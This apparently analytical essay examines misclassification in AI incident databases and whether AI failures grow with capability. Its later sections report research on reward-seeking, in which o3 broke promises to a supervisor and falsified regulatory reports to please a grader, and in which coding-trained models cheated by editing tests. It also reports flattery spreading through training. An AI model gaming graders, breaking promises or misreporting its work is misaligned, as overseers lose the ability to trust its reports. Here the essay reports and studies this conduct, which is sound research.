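The Rogan–Gladen correction is more useful when the error rates have to come from outside the database, but those rates must still apply to it. Edwards and colleagues call such rates "transportable". For example, rates measured on cases that went to court may not hold for private companies' models.

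*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated judge that reviewed the work of AI agents that handle transactions. In one batch, the judge flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Correcting the count for the judge's error rates can't recover those defects, because with no flags the estimate is zero or less. For batches with some flags, the judge's sensitivity of roughly 0.2 implied three to six times as many defects as it had reported. That range is given only as an order-of-magnitude illustration, because nobody had measured the judge's specificity.

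Checking the cause of an AI incident is also much harder than repeating a blood test. It may require internal details, such as whether a developer's instructions to its human raters skewed the feedback used to train a model (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*).

### Real and false trends

Imperfect data can still show the right trend, as its defenders often say, but that depends on whether the errors stay the same. The table starts from the same example and changes one thing at a time.

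| Illustrative case | True share | Sensitivity | Specificity | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.565 |
| Learned failures become more common | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.675 |
| People call more things AI | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.705 |

In the second row the error rates are constant, and the observed share rises because the true share has risen. But the observed share rises by only 11 percentage points when the true share rises by 20, because constant error rates multiply every change by Se + Sp − 1, which is 0.55 here.

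Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, argue that stable biases cancel out when analysts compare two periods using a fixed method. This is true of incidents that a database misses. If it catches one in ten incidents in both years and the actual number doubles, the recorded number doubles too. Wrongly labelled incidents don't cancel in the same way, because they add to both years' totals but don't increase in proportion to the true cases. In the example, the true share grows by two-thirds, while the observed share grows by less than a fifth.

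In the third row, the only change is that people use the label more freely. Specificity falls from 0.60 to 0.40, and the observed share rises by 14 points, more than it did when learned failures really had become more common. Someone comparing the two charts would therefore be more alarmed by the change in labeling than by the real increase in failures.

This is differential misclassification, in which the error rate differs between the groups or periods being compared. If the analyst doesn't notice that the specificity has changed, correcting for misclassification makes the distortion worse. Putting the new observed share of 0.705 into the formula with the old specificity gives an estimated true share of about 0.55. The analyst would then wrongly conclude, with apparent support from a recognised statistical method, that the share of learned failures has nearly doubled.

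Differential errors can hide a real rise too. Suppose the true share of learned failures rises from 0.30 to 0.50, but companies get better at blaming their staff, so coders now recognise only half of these failures. With specificity still at 0.60, the observed share falls from 0.565 to 0.45.

Both kinds of error probably change over time. Vendors relabel ordinary software during a boom, as Scott and Yampolskiy observed, and a headline writer in 2026 called Nebraska's assessment formula an "AI program". Using the same language model and instructions for every year doesn't solve the problem. If journalists now write "AI" where they once wrote "algorithm", the classifier will make different mistakes on new articles than on old ones. An analyst therefore needs a checked sample from each period. Comparisons between industries or companies also need a checked sample from each, since a court may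 force a welfare agency to publish its formula while a bank's credit model stays private.

### Three causes and one budget

So far the example has grouped fixed rules and human errors together as "other". In practice, coders probably mistake fixed-rule failures for model failures more often than they do human errors, because a faulty formula is also software. Suppose that of 100 incidents, 40 came from fixed rules, 30 from human error and 30 from learned behaviour, and that coders label 60%, 40% and 90% of them, respectively, as "model failure".

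| Cause (illustrative) | Incidents | Rate of "model failure" label | Labelled | Not labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 40 | 0.6 | 24 | 16 |
| Human error | 30 | 0.4 | 12 | 18 |
| Learned behaviour | 30 | 0.9 | 27 | 3 |
| Total | 100 | | 63 | 37 |

So 63 of every 100 incidents are labelled "model failure", but learned behaviour accounts for only 27 of those 63, or 43 per cent. Epidemiologists call this percentage the positive predictive value, and *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the general formula for it. Anyone who picks a record labelled "model failure" needs this figure to judge how likely it is that a model failed.

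If coders label the other 37 incidents correctly, they attribute 66 incidents in total to learned behaviour. An agency that divides $1 million for prevention according to the labels would then spend $660,000 on better model training, $160,000 on auditing rules and $180,000 on supporting operators. Rule audits would get the least money, although they address the most common cause. Dividing the money by the true causes would give $300,000 to training, $400,000 to rule audits and $300,000 to operator support.

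The mistake also leads the agency to misjudge what works. Suppose the new training prevents half of all learned failures. Managers who trust the labels expect the 63 "model failures" to fall by half, to about 32. But they fall by only 13 or 14, to about 50, because the training does nothing for the 36 mislabelled cases. The managers may well decide that the training was disappointing and cut it.

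Splitting the causes also shows a weakness in the two-way formula. Its specificity is an average across all incidents that aren't learned failures, so it changes with the mix of their causes. If 20 incidents came from fixed rules and 50 from human error, the number labelled as learned failures would drop from 63 to 59, even though learned failures were just as common and coders treated each cause as before.

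Even a correct count of incidents isn't enough to set a budget, because incidents differ in severity and in how much they cost to prevent. One formula can cut thousands of people's care and appear as a single incident, and a faulty rule may cost very little to fix once someone has read it. When several conditions were all necessary for the harm, as in the Uber crash, it can make sense to remove the cheapest one, whether or not an investigator called it the main cause. But managers can weigh severity and cost sensibly only if they know what caused the incidents.

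### Matching safeguards to causes

Hoffmann argues that performance standards and testing can reduce AI failures but don't address a supervisor's fatigue. Security measures can reduce misuse of AI systems and attacks on them, but they don't prevent harm from a scheduling program that works as designed and disrupts employees' lives. For that kind of harm, Hoffmann recommends assessing a system's likely effects before deployment and consulting the people it will affect.

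Some obvious remedies are less effective than they seem. Filters that stop a language model from writing phishing emails will probably also stop it from writing some ordinary emails. Explanations of a system's output, which designers add to help reviewers catch mistakes, have sometimes made reviewers' biases worse. People who know little about AI tend to rely on it too much, but Hoffmann cites research in which people who knew more distrusted it excessively and made less accurate decisions. An agency that correctly traces its incidents to human error therefore still has to find out which kind of support helps its staff.

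Hoffmann's "AI failure" category similarly combines failures that call for different checks. A test set may reveal that a trained model does badly on unusual cases. For a formula like the one in Arkansas, comparing the installed version with the published one would be quicker, but engineers would learn nothing about a neural network that way. An organisation that knows only that it has had an "AI failure" cannot tell which check to pay for.

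### A security list that corrected its counts

Few people who set priorities from incident data correct for label errors. Lambros and Wilson (2026) attempted to do so in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, which compares the list's expert ranking with public incident records. The Top 10 is a list of security risks in software built on large language models, published by OWASP, a nonprofit security community. Companies use it to decide which risks get a safeguard or a test. Lambros and Wilson help lead the OWASP project, but their analysis is not an official release.

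Researchers gathered 7,714 incidents, most of them from databases of software vulnerabilities, and used three language models to sort 6,639 of these into 20 candidate risks. A person then checked samples to measure precision, the share of incidents given a label that belonged under it. Precision was 93 per cent for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. It was 13 per cent for weaknesses in vector databases, which store text as lists of numbers so that a model can search it by meaning. About seven out of eight incidents given that label therefore belonged elsewhere.

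The count for a single category can be corrected by multiplying the number of labelled incidents by precision and dividing by sensitivity. If a category has 100 labelled incidents and a precision of 13 per cent, only 13 are genuine. If coders find a quarter of all genuine cases, the true total is 52. Lambros and Wilson used a more elaborate statistical model that also carries the uncertainty through to the final ranks. They mistakenly say that low precision leads to "large upward corrections". Low precision is a reason to lower a count, which should be raised only to account for missed incidents.

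After correction, the ranking by incidents agreed only weakly with the expert ranking, which came from a vote of about 29 practitioners. Cohen's kappa was 0.20, with a 90 per cent interval from −0.16 to 0.57, so the agreement might be no better than chance. Misinformation ranked second by incidents but thirteenth in the vote, while prompt injection ranked twelfth by incidents but first in the vote.

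The evidence is too weak to conclude that the experts were wrong about misinformation. Many of those incidents came from AIAAIC's news-based collection, but every direct check of precision had used the vulnerability databases. For the news-based incidents, Lambros and Wilson had to start from an assumed precision that averaged one-half. For 16 of the 20 risks they also had to assume the sensitivity, at about 1 per cent, which makes each genuine incident stand for roughly 100. The categories also overlap, since a fake video that spreads a political lie is misinformation, a deliberate abuse of AI and an attack through images. People who checked the labels found such cases hard to assign, and an error rate cannot correct a count when there is no agreed right label.

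Lambros and Wilson also give two accounts of how they handled irrelevant incidents that are hard to reconcile. They say that 2,394 records fell outside the list's scope, most of them involving other kinds of AI, such as facial recognition, but later say that the classifier behind the ranking never used the "out of scope" category. If so, it assigned irrelevant incidents to one of the listed risks. They acknowledge that adjusting for missed cases can't restore a category that a classifier never uses.

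The paper calls the ranking robust because four "frontier" language models failed to improve on it. This is weaker evidence than it sounds because three of the four appear to be the same models that labelled the incidents.

The final ranking gave the experts' vote three-quarters of the weight and the incident data one-quarter. Three risks for which the data were too poor, including the one with 13 per cent precision, were ranked by the vote alone. Misinformation came seventh on the published list. The one-quarter weight is a judgement, but it seems sensible for data of this quality, and using it is more honest than the usual practice of printing the raw counts.

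### From 8 in 92 to about half

Threat models, which describe how harm could come about, often start with a choice between preparing for accidents and preparing for people who mean harm. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) used the AI Incident Database (AIID) to compare how common the two were. It found some degree of malicious intent in 8 of the database's 92 incidents and said that, if these examples were representative, less than 10 per cent of AI incidents resulted from malice. MIT's tracker covers the same database, which is now much larger, and classifies about half of its incidents as intentional.

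Between the two counts, the world changed, and so did the way incidents were collected and coded. These figures alone are therefore not enough reason for someone who planned for accidents in 2021 to plan mainly for criminals now.

The coding is the easiest to examine. In three of Williams and Yampolskiy's eight cases, people manipulated an AI system into showing inappropriate content or producing hate speech. Two were hacks, one that fooled a biometric check and one that stole cryptocurrency. Another was a fake recording of a public official. In the last two, the supposed malice was the software's. A video game's AI exploited a bug to overpower human players, and Wikipedia bots kept undoing one another's edits. Without those two, the count is 6 in 92.

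In CSET's first round of coding, which covered 100 early incidents, annotators marked 72 as accidents, 4 as "deliberate or expected" and 24 as unclear, according to the AI Incident Database. They counted an event as an accident if nobody responsible for the system had expected it to behave roughly as it did. If strangers trick a chatbot into posting hate speech and its developer is surprised, the event is an accident under CSET's definition, but Williams and Yampolskiy would count it as malicious.

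MIT's definition of "intentional" covers any risk that occurs as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, which is much broader than malice. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page, which holds an earlier set of the tracker's labels, lists 416 of 988 incidents (42 per cent) as intentional. It lists a human as the main cause of only 281 incidents, and neither a human nor AI as the main cause of eight. Even if all 289 of those were intentional, at least 127 incidents must be labelled both as intentional and as caused mainly by AI, so the figure of 416 isn't a count of people who set out to do harm.

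MIT's separate category for malicious actors and misuse is a better match for the 2021 question. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* put 51 per cent of incidents under "intentional" but 35 per cent under malicious actors.

| Coding of the AIID | Incidents | Category | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Yampolskiy | 92 | Some malicious intent | 9% |
| CSET, first edition | 100 | Deliberate or expected | 4%, with 24% unclear |
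| MIT labels, earlier set | 988 | Intentional | 42% |
| MIT labels, earlier set | 988 | Malicious actors and misuse | 29% |
| MIT tracker, later version | About 1,200 | Intentional | 51% |
| MIT tracker, later version | About 1,200 | Malicious actors and misuse | 35% |

In the closest possible like-for-like comparison, the share rose from 9 to 35 per cent rather than from 9 to 51. That is still roughly a fourfold rise, and a change of coding scheme is unlikely to explain all of it. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, one automated process classified every year's incidents, and the share it classified as intentional has risen every year since 2021. The process could still make different mistakes on different kinds of incident, because a deepfake scam, for example, is easier to recognise as intentional than a rigged search ranking.

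Convincing fake voices and videos were hard to make in 2021 and are now cheap to make. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, systems that generate video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents. In the version that gave the 35 per cent figure, fraud, scams and targeted manipulation made up 329 of the 426 incidents classified under malicious actors.

The way incidents are collected could also produce much the same pattern. Suppose that one harmful event in five is malicious, and that journalists report 10 per cent of the malicious events but 2 per cent of the accidents. Of every 1,000 events, 20 malicious ones and 16 accidents reach the news, and malice appears to cause 56 per cent of incidents. Every label is correct, so the Rogan–Gladen formula would not change this figure. If journalists reported a larger fraction of deepfake frauds each year, the malicious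 share would rise even if fraud became no more common.

Shares can also mislead because they must add up to 100 per cent. If a database goes from 50 model failures among 100 incidents to 80 among 240, the number of failures has risen but their share has fallen from a half to a third. So the rise in intentional incidents is no reason to think that models have become less prone to fail.

The simplest way to test whether coding explains the difference would be to look up the tracker's labels for Williams and Yampolskiy's 92 incidents. If about eight are also labeled malicious there, coding does not explain it. Separating real differences in incidents from differences in how they were collected is harder and requires evidence that doesn't come from news reports, such as banks' fraud records or surveys of victims.

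The unit of counting can also matter a great deal. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AIID for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm among US users or failed to discourage it. They found two records for 2024, with one victim each, and 12 for 2025, with between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm. Nearly all of that increase came from two records, one based on OpenAI's statistics about its users and the other on a survey of harmful chatbot characters. Using company data and other sources, they estimated that the number of harmful conversations had grown from about 2.4 million to 4 million, or 1.7 times. Their estimate applies ChatGPT's figures to all chatbots, but it is far more believable than a rise of several thousandfold.

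### Incident data under the EU's code of practice

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, requires companies that sign up to write scenarios for each serious risk, gather information about it, model how it could arise, and estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be. Reviewing incident databases is one of eight suggested ways to gather the information. The final estimate can be a rating such as "moderate" or a range of probabilities.

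Hoffmann proposes using the six mechanisms of harm from CSET's report as a starting point for the modelling step. They would be a useful checklist, because a company that thinks mostly about what its model can do might otherwise forget to write scenarios in which human reviewers simply accept the machine's answer, or in which a system does harm while working properly.

The numbers behind the mechanisms are much less suitable for estimating risk. Hoffmann warns that the mix of incidents in the database may not match the world, so the share of "AI failures" in CSET's random sample can't be used as a probability. Most of the incidents also involve systems that the code doesn't cover. It applies only to the most advanced general-purpose models, and the experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter assumed that it would cover five to 15 companies. Arkansas's formula and face-recognition systems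 built for the police are far outside its scope.

A wrongly labelled case can distort a scenario even if it isn't used in any statistics. A company considering how a welfare agency might use its language model to allocate care might find the Arkansas case under "AI failure", write a scenario in which the model misjudges people's needs, and test it with a few thousand sample claims. But in Arkansas, a vendor installed the wrong version of a rule, nobody in the department could explain the results, and nearly everyone who appealed lost. All of this could happen again with a language model in place of the flowchart, and tests of the model alone would not reveal it. The code asks companies to consider the software into which others may build their models, so a company that knew what happened in Arkansas could include these failures in its scenario.

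### When an incident list is enough

People who maintain incident databases can fairly reply that much of this criticism misses their purpose, which is to help others learn what might go wrong. They never promised a statistical sample. The AI Incident Database's *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* disclaims "one canonical source of truth". Sidhu and colleagues distinguish between analysing a single incident to reconstruct what happened and why, and analysing many together, which requires a shared classification and reporting system.

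The defence is good when the aim is to find possible failures, because one well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen. The Hugging Face intrusion established that agents can leave a test and attack another company, and a safety team should prepare for that whether it has happened once or fifty times. An unrepresentative list may even be better for this purpose, since a random sample would contain few of the strange incidents that people learn most from.

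But the defence holds only if the record describes the mechanism correctly. A duplicate record does little harm to someone looking for ideas, but they will look in the wrong place if a formula is described as a neural network. The list also omits dangers that have not yet caused a public incident. In the OWASP comparison, experts ranked poisoning of an AI agent's long-term memory fourth, but it ranked sixteenth by incidents. Lambros and Wilson attribute the gap to the threat being new, and a team that ruled it out for lack of cases would be taking a foolish risk.

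The defence fails once someone uses the length of the list to decide what matters. This can happen even if nobody counts the entries. If a team has time to prepare for only ten of fifty scenarios, the ones it has read about most often will seem the most likely. Without reliable frequencies, the team can choose by severity and by how easily it can prevent each harm, and treat likelihood as a rough range.

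Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate, not even a rough range, when the plausible values span more than two orders of magnitude or experts cannot agree. They use incident databases for detail and as a lower limit on harm, since at least the recorded cases happened. That limit holds only if the records describe the harm correctly. When they applied their method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams, they could not tell whether either was getting worse, partly because attackers don't disclose their activity and failed attacks go unreported.

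## Do AI failures grow with capability? Incident records against controlled experiments

Researchers have used lists of incidents to draw opposite conclusions about whether AI failures grow with capability, meaning how well a system performs difficult tasks. In *Predicting future AI failures from historic examples*, Yampolskiy (2019) concluded that AI will fail more often and more seriously. Hoffmann concluded from the AIID that harm has had little to do with capability so far. The disagreement matters to lawmakers, who must decide whether to focus on the few most capable models or on every system that agencies and companies deploy.

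### Yampolskiy's extrapolation from sixteen failures

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, had made the same prediction three years earlier and printed a list of failures to support it. (The co-author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, is evidently a joke.) The argument runs as follows:

1. Failures of AI have followed an "exponential trend" since 1959.
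2. The failures on the list came from the intelligence that the systems were meant to have, and not from ordinary bugs or hacking.
3. AI became much more capable over the same period.
4. Failures therefore increase with capability, and will go on increasing "proportionate to AIs' capability".

The list is weak evidence for the trend. It has 16 entries: three from before 2010, three from 2010 to 2013, and ten from 2015 and 2016, just before publication. Recent events are easier to remember and to find online. The list also includes only the first occurrence of each kind of failure, so it doesn't measure how often any of them happens. For example, image-tagging software labelled black people as gorillas in 2015, and repeats of that mistake in 2016 would not have added an entry. New kinds of product bring new kinds of failure, so a list of first occurrences will grow as companies find more uses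 for AI, even if every product works better than the one it replaced.

Yampolskiy and Spellchecker saw early that incidents can be misclassified by cause. They wrote that most media examples of AI failure turn out "on closer examination" to have other causes, which a nearly identical passage published by Mind Matters (2020) gives as "bugs in code or mistakes in design". Their definition of an AI failure roughly matches a failure of learned behaviour. One of their examples is a vision system that learned to recognise the backgrounds of photographs instead of the tanks its designers wanted it to recognise. They excluded early accidents with industrial robots because the robots' intelligence had not caused them.

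But the list includes the Soviet false alarm of 1983, the flash crash of 2010 and a robot that killed a man at a Volkswagen plant in 2015. Volkswagen said at the time that early findings pointed to human error.

Some entries record failures that came from too little capability. The General Problem Solver of 1959 could not solve real-world problems, and in 2016 Google's Go program, AlphaGo, lost a game to a human champion. More capability fixed the second failure. Within a year, a stronger version of AlphaGo had won 60 online games against top professionals without losing any.

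Yampolskiy and Spellchecker base their prediction about the seriousness of failures on how much an advanced AI could affect, so counting the chatbots' mistakes on the list neither strengthens nor weakens it. They argue that a general AI could make mistakes "impacting everything", and that one failure by a superintelligent system might leave no chance of recovery.

### CSET's claim of a weak correlation

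Hoffmann observes that many incidents in the AIID involve single-purpose systems, which usually need far less computing power than general-purpose models. Hoffmann therefore concludes that risk of harm "correlates only weakly with model capabilities", and that policies aimed at models trained with the most computing power will miss much of the harm.

Hoffmann makes the claim with varying strength. One passage says that a system's propensity to harm is "not always tied to its capabilities", which a single example could prove. Another calls computing power "an inadequate predictor" of harm, which requires much more evidence. Hoffmann did not calculate a correlation between capability and harm, and the CSET report has no capability scores for the systems involved and no figures for how widely people used them.

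Incident databases omit systems that caused no harm, so readers cannot use them to compare incident rates. Suppose organisations run 90,000 simple systems and 1,000 highly capable ones, and that 900 of the simple systems and 100 of the capable ones each cause one incident. Simple systems then account for 90 per cent of the incidents, and a reader of the database might think capability hardly matters. But 10 per cent of the capable systems caused an incident, compared with 1 per cent of the simple ones.

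Hoffmann also groups together examples with different causes. They include the Arkansas formula and online shops, such as Naver and Coupang, that allegedly rigged their search rankings to favour their own products. A shop can rig its rankings with a sophisticated algorithm or a crude one. Including such cases can make capability and harm look less closely related overall, but they are not evidence about whether learned failures grow with capability.

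One observation in the report suggests the opposite. Hoffmann notes that malicious misuse in the AIID involves general-purpose models more often than specialised ones, and that general-purpose models are particularly easy to misuse because they do many tasks well. Hoffmann also attributes the recent surge in incidents to wider use of AI. That is probably right, but Hoffmann treats wider use as the main explanation without measuring it. CSET's *Key Takeaways From "The Mechanisms of AI Harm"*, a short summary of the report, is more careful about the future and concedes that the pattern "may evolve" as general-purpose models spread through the economy and public administration.

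Hoffmann's cases do show that simple systems can cause serious harm. American courts used a program called COMPAS to predict whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica analysed scores for more than 18,000 people and found that the program wrongly rated black defendants as high risk almost twice as often as white ones. One judge admitted that the score had led to a harsher sentence. In Chicago, police responded to about 70 alerts a day from the gunfire detector ShotSpotter, and they took longer than before to reach people who had called 911.

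Another program, NarxCare, scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. Some doctors fear losing their licences if they ignore a high score, so people with chronic pain have struggled to get medicine they need.

These cases are enough to support Hoffmann's main recommendation, that governments should not focus only on the most advanced models. The recommendation would be sound even if capability and harm turned out to be closely correlated.

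### What a count of incidents contains

The number of incidents that a database should expect to record is a sum over causes:

recorded incidents = sum over causes of (exposure × failure rate × chance of being reported)

Exposure is how much people use systems of a given kind, and the failure rate is the number of harmful failures per use. The chance of being reported is the share of those failures that reach the database. In this illustrative example, every label is correct, so none of the change comes from the label errors that the Rogan–Gladen formula corrects.

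| Cause (illustrative) | Earlier year | Later year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 60 | 60 | None |
| Human error | 30 | 30 | None |
| Learned behaviour | 10 | 40 | Fourfold |
| Total | 100 | 130 | Up 30% |

If models became far more capable between the two years, an analyst who saw only the total might well conclude that capability and failure are weakly related. Separating the causes shows that learned failures quadrupled. Models could still have become more reliable, because if people used learned systems eight times as much in the later year and the chance of a failure being reported stayed the same, the failure rate per use halved.

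Other assumptions give quite different answers for the same rise from 10 to 40:

| Use of learned systems | Chance of being reported | Implied failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Eight times as much | Doubled | A quarter of the old rate |
| Eight times as much | Unchanged | Half |
| Four times as much | Unchanged | The same |
| Twice as much | Unchanged | Double |
| Eight times as much | Fell to a quarter | Double |

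Both the count and the rate are useful. A regulator deciding how many investigators to hire needs to know that there are four times as many cases, while an engineer choosing between an old model and a new one needs the rate. Yampolskiy predicts how often failures will happen in total, and Hoffmann writes about how prone a system is to cause harm. The total could rise steeply even as each use became safer. Greater capability can cause this, because people give more work to a system that does it well.

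Users also give more capable models harder work, which can make even the failure rate misleading. Suppose an old model fails on 5 per cent of short tasks, and users don't trust it with long ones. A new model fails on 2 per cent of short tasks and 10 per cent of long ones. If users give it equal numbers of each, its overall failure rate is 6 per cent, so it looks worse than the old model even though it fails less often on short tasks.

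### Reward-seeking over one training run

Experiments can avoid this problem by giving the same tasks to different models, or to the same model at different stages of training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's o3 model at four stages of one training run. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

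In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The model may learn to do what its developers intended, or it may learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that, which researchers call reward-seeking. Both kinds of model behave the same way as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended.

In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026), who co-authored the study, distinguishes reward-seeking, which concerns a model's reasons, from reward hacking, which concerns its actions. A model that decides against cheating on its code's tests because it predicts a grader would notice is reward-seeking, but it has not hacked anything. Conversely, a program that steered a boat in circles in a racing game to collect points was reward hacking without any concept of a reward.

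To tell the two kinds of model apart, Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of the same model to hold opposite beliefs about what graders and OpenAI's leaders want. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI's leaders want honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. In the test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise.

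| Stage of training | Broke its promise when trained to believe the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke its promise when trained to believe the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise more often than the early one under one belief about what the grader wanted, and less often under the other. Further training therefore made the model's honesty depend much more on that belief. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, gave a similar result.

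The researchers also tried harmless preferences, such as whether code should use single or double quotation marks. They set the grader against users, OpenAI's leaders or a fictional European law, and trained 36 versions of the model for each of the four stages. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training. The change was much smaller when the documents set two other authorities against each other, so the late model had not just become better at absorbing documents. But two of the four main coding tests gave mixed results.

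To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models that had learned to cheat by editing the tests when Redwood Research trained them on coding tasks. On one coding test, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points before this training and 86 after it. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the average rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood separately had the impression that Kimi had learned to seek reward less strongly, which is some reason to trust the measurement.

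It is unclear whether the finding extends beyond o3. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after similar training, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on one model, so it doesn't overturn the original result. Højmark and colleagues had also warned that finding no effect in a new model might only mean the documents had not worked well. The warning is reasonable, but it makes their claim hard to refute.

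Their experiment varied the amount of reinforcement learning, which is not the same as varying capability. A model that gained the same abilities from training on more text, or from training with a better grader, might not become as reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues cite signs of the same tendency in newer models. METR, for instance, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software set-up. But these are finished models that differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show that capability is the cause. The UK AI Security Institute also reported in December 2026 that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee.

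### How unrewarded traits spread

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, explain how training can make a trait more common when nobody rewards it. They borrow an equation from evolutionary biology, where a trait can spread because it tends to occur together with something that helps animals reproduce. For a trait that can be seen in a model's answers, such as flattery, the change in its average level after one training step is:

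ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

Here, s measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and ω is the factor by which the training step multiplies the answer's probability. The covariance, Cov, is positive if answers with the trait tend to gain probability and negative if they tend to lose it.

Suppose half of a model's answers flatter the user, and 60 per cent of the flattering answers are correct, compared with 40 per cent of the others. A training step rewards only correctness, making each correct answer 1.2 times as likely as before and each wrong one 0.8 times as likely. The share of flattering answers rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × (0.6 × 1.2 + 0.4 × 0.8) = 0.52, even though the step doesn't reward flattery itself. If the two correctness rates were swapped, the same step would reduce the share to 0.48.

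Soubki and colleagues simulated this with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each. They kept the reward function fixed and varied how common an unrewarded trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with good actions. The trait became more common when it correlated with good actions and less common when it correlated with bad ones.

They then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a user's hint, which was right between 10 and 90 per cent of the time depending on the experiment, and only correct answers earned a reward. Over 100 training steps, the equation closely tracked changes in how strongly wrong hints influenced the model's answers. Researchers can therefore measure the process in a real language model, but they cannot use the equation to forecast it, because they can calculate ω only after each training step.

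These results count against any general rule that failures grow or shrink with capability. A training run that improves a model's arithmetic can spread or suppress a bad trait, depending on which answers happen to show that trait.

Reward-seeking may be a special case because it can increase reward in many different tasks. A trick that fools one grader may not work on another, but working out what each grader rewards can help with all of them. *Physics of RL* explores this with a simplified mathematical model and hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. If that is right, the varied training that makes models broadly useful would also encourage reward-seeking. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help researchers test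 the hypothesis.

Developers can also reward good traits directly. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) repeated an OpenAI experiment by training a small open model on scenarios that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and accepting correction. The model also improved on separate alignment tests. Other models improved much less, perhaps because the training data weren't good enough for them or they had less room to improve. Still, the experiment shows that the behavior rewarded in training can matter, as well as the amount of training.

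### Systematic errors and random ones

Capability may also change the kind of mistakes a model makes. Many warnings about advanced AI concern a system that consistently pursues the wrong goal, which calls for different precautions from one that fails unpredictably. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured the difference by giving models the same question many times, usually at least 30. They divided the error into two parts:

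error = bias² + variance

A model's error is all bias if it picks the same wrong answer every time, but includes variance if its answers vary between attempts. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". A fixed rule such as the Arkansas formula always gives the same output for the same input, so its error-incoherence would be zero.

The researchers tested three commercial models from 2025 and the Qwen3 family of open models, using science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that was random. Hard questions take longer, but that only partly explains the pattern. Among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were much less consistent, although about as accurate.

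Model size had a less regular effect. On easy questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent than those of smaller ones. On the hardest questions, the random share of error stayed the same or grew with size, but that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained models of different sizes on the artificial task of imitating a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a curve. Larger models had less bias (consistent error) and less variance (random error), but bias fell much faster, so a larger share of the remaining error was random.

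The random share of a model's error can rise even when its random error falls. Suppose a small model has an error score of 40, with 30 from bias and 10 from variance, and a large model has a score of 15, with 6 from bias and 9 from variance. The random share is 25 per cent for the small model and 60 per cent for the large one, although the large model has less of both kinds of error. In the Qwen3 tests, larger models performed better at every level of difficulty and improved fastest on the hardest questions.

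Hägele and colleagues expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence supports this for tasks with clear right answers, where they believe there was no meaningful gap between what training rewarded and what developers wanted. They acknowledge that where such a gap exists, systematic error could come to dominate as models improve.

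Højmark and colleagues studied such a gap, so the two sets of results don't conflict. The same model could become less predictable over a long task and also more likely to tailor its work to its grader.

Random errors are easier to fix in a test than in use. When the researchers averaged a model's answers over several attempts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts. But averaging can't undo an action that an agent has already taken, such as deleting a customer's files.

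### Older studies of model size

Earlier research had found trends that changed direction as models grew. The 2021 paper "TruthfulQA" found that the largest models of the time were generally the least truthful, because they had learned more of the false beliefs that people write down. A later contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, collected 11 tasks on which larger models did worse. When other researchers tested a still larger model, performance recovered on six of the tasks. These models are now obsolete, but the results show the risk of extending a trend from a few model sizes.

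### Which failures grow and which shrink

The experiments suggest different answers for different failures.

| Failure | As capability or training increases | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on tasks with a clear right answer | Shrink | Strong for the kinds of task tested |
| Systematic errors on such tasks | Shrink, often faster than random errors | Moderate; clearest in an artificial task |
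| Random share of errors during long reasoning | Grows with the length of the reasoning | Fairly strong, across several model families |
| Random share of errors on the hardest questions | May grow with model size | Weak; the trend is noisy |
| Siding with the grader against developers or users | Grew during one reinforcement learning run | Moderate for o3; not found in Olmo 3 |
| Traits that training does not reward | Grow or shrink, depending on what they accompany | Good in simulation and in one small model |
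| Faults in fixed rules | No direct relation | Follows from how fixed rules work |
| Human error in supervising AI | Unclear | No controlled comparison here |

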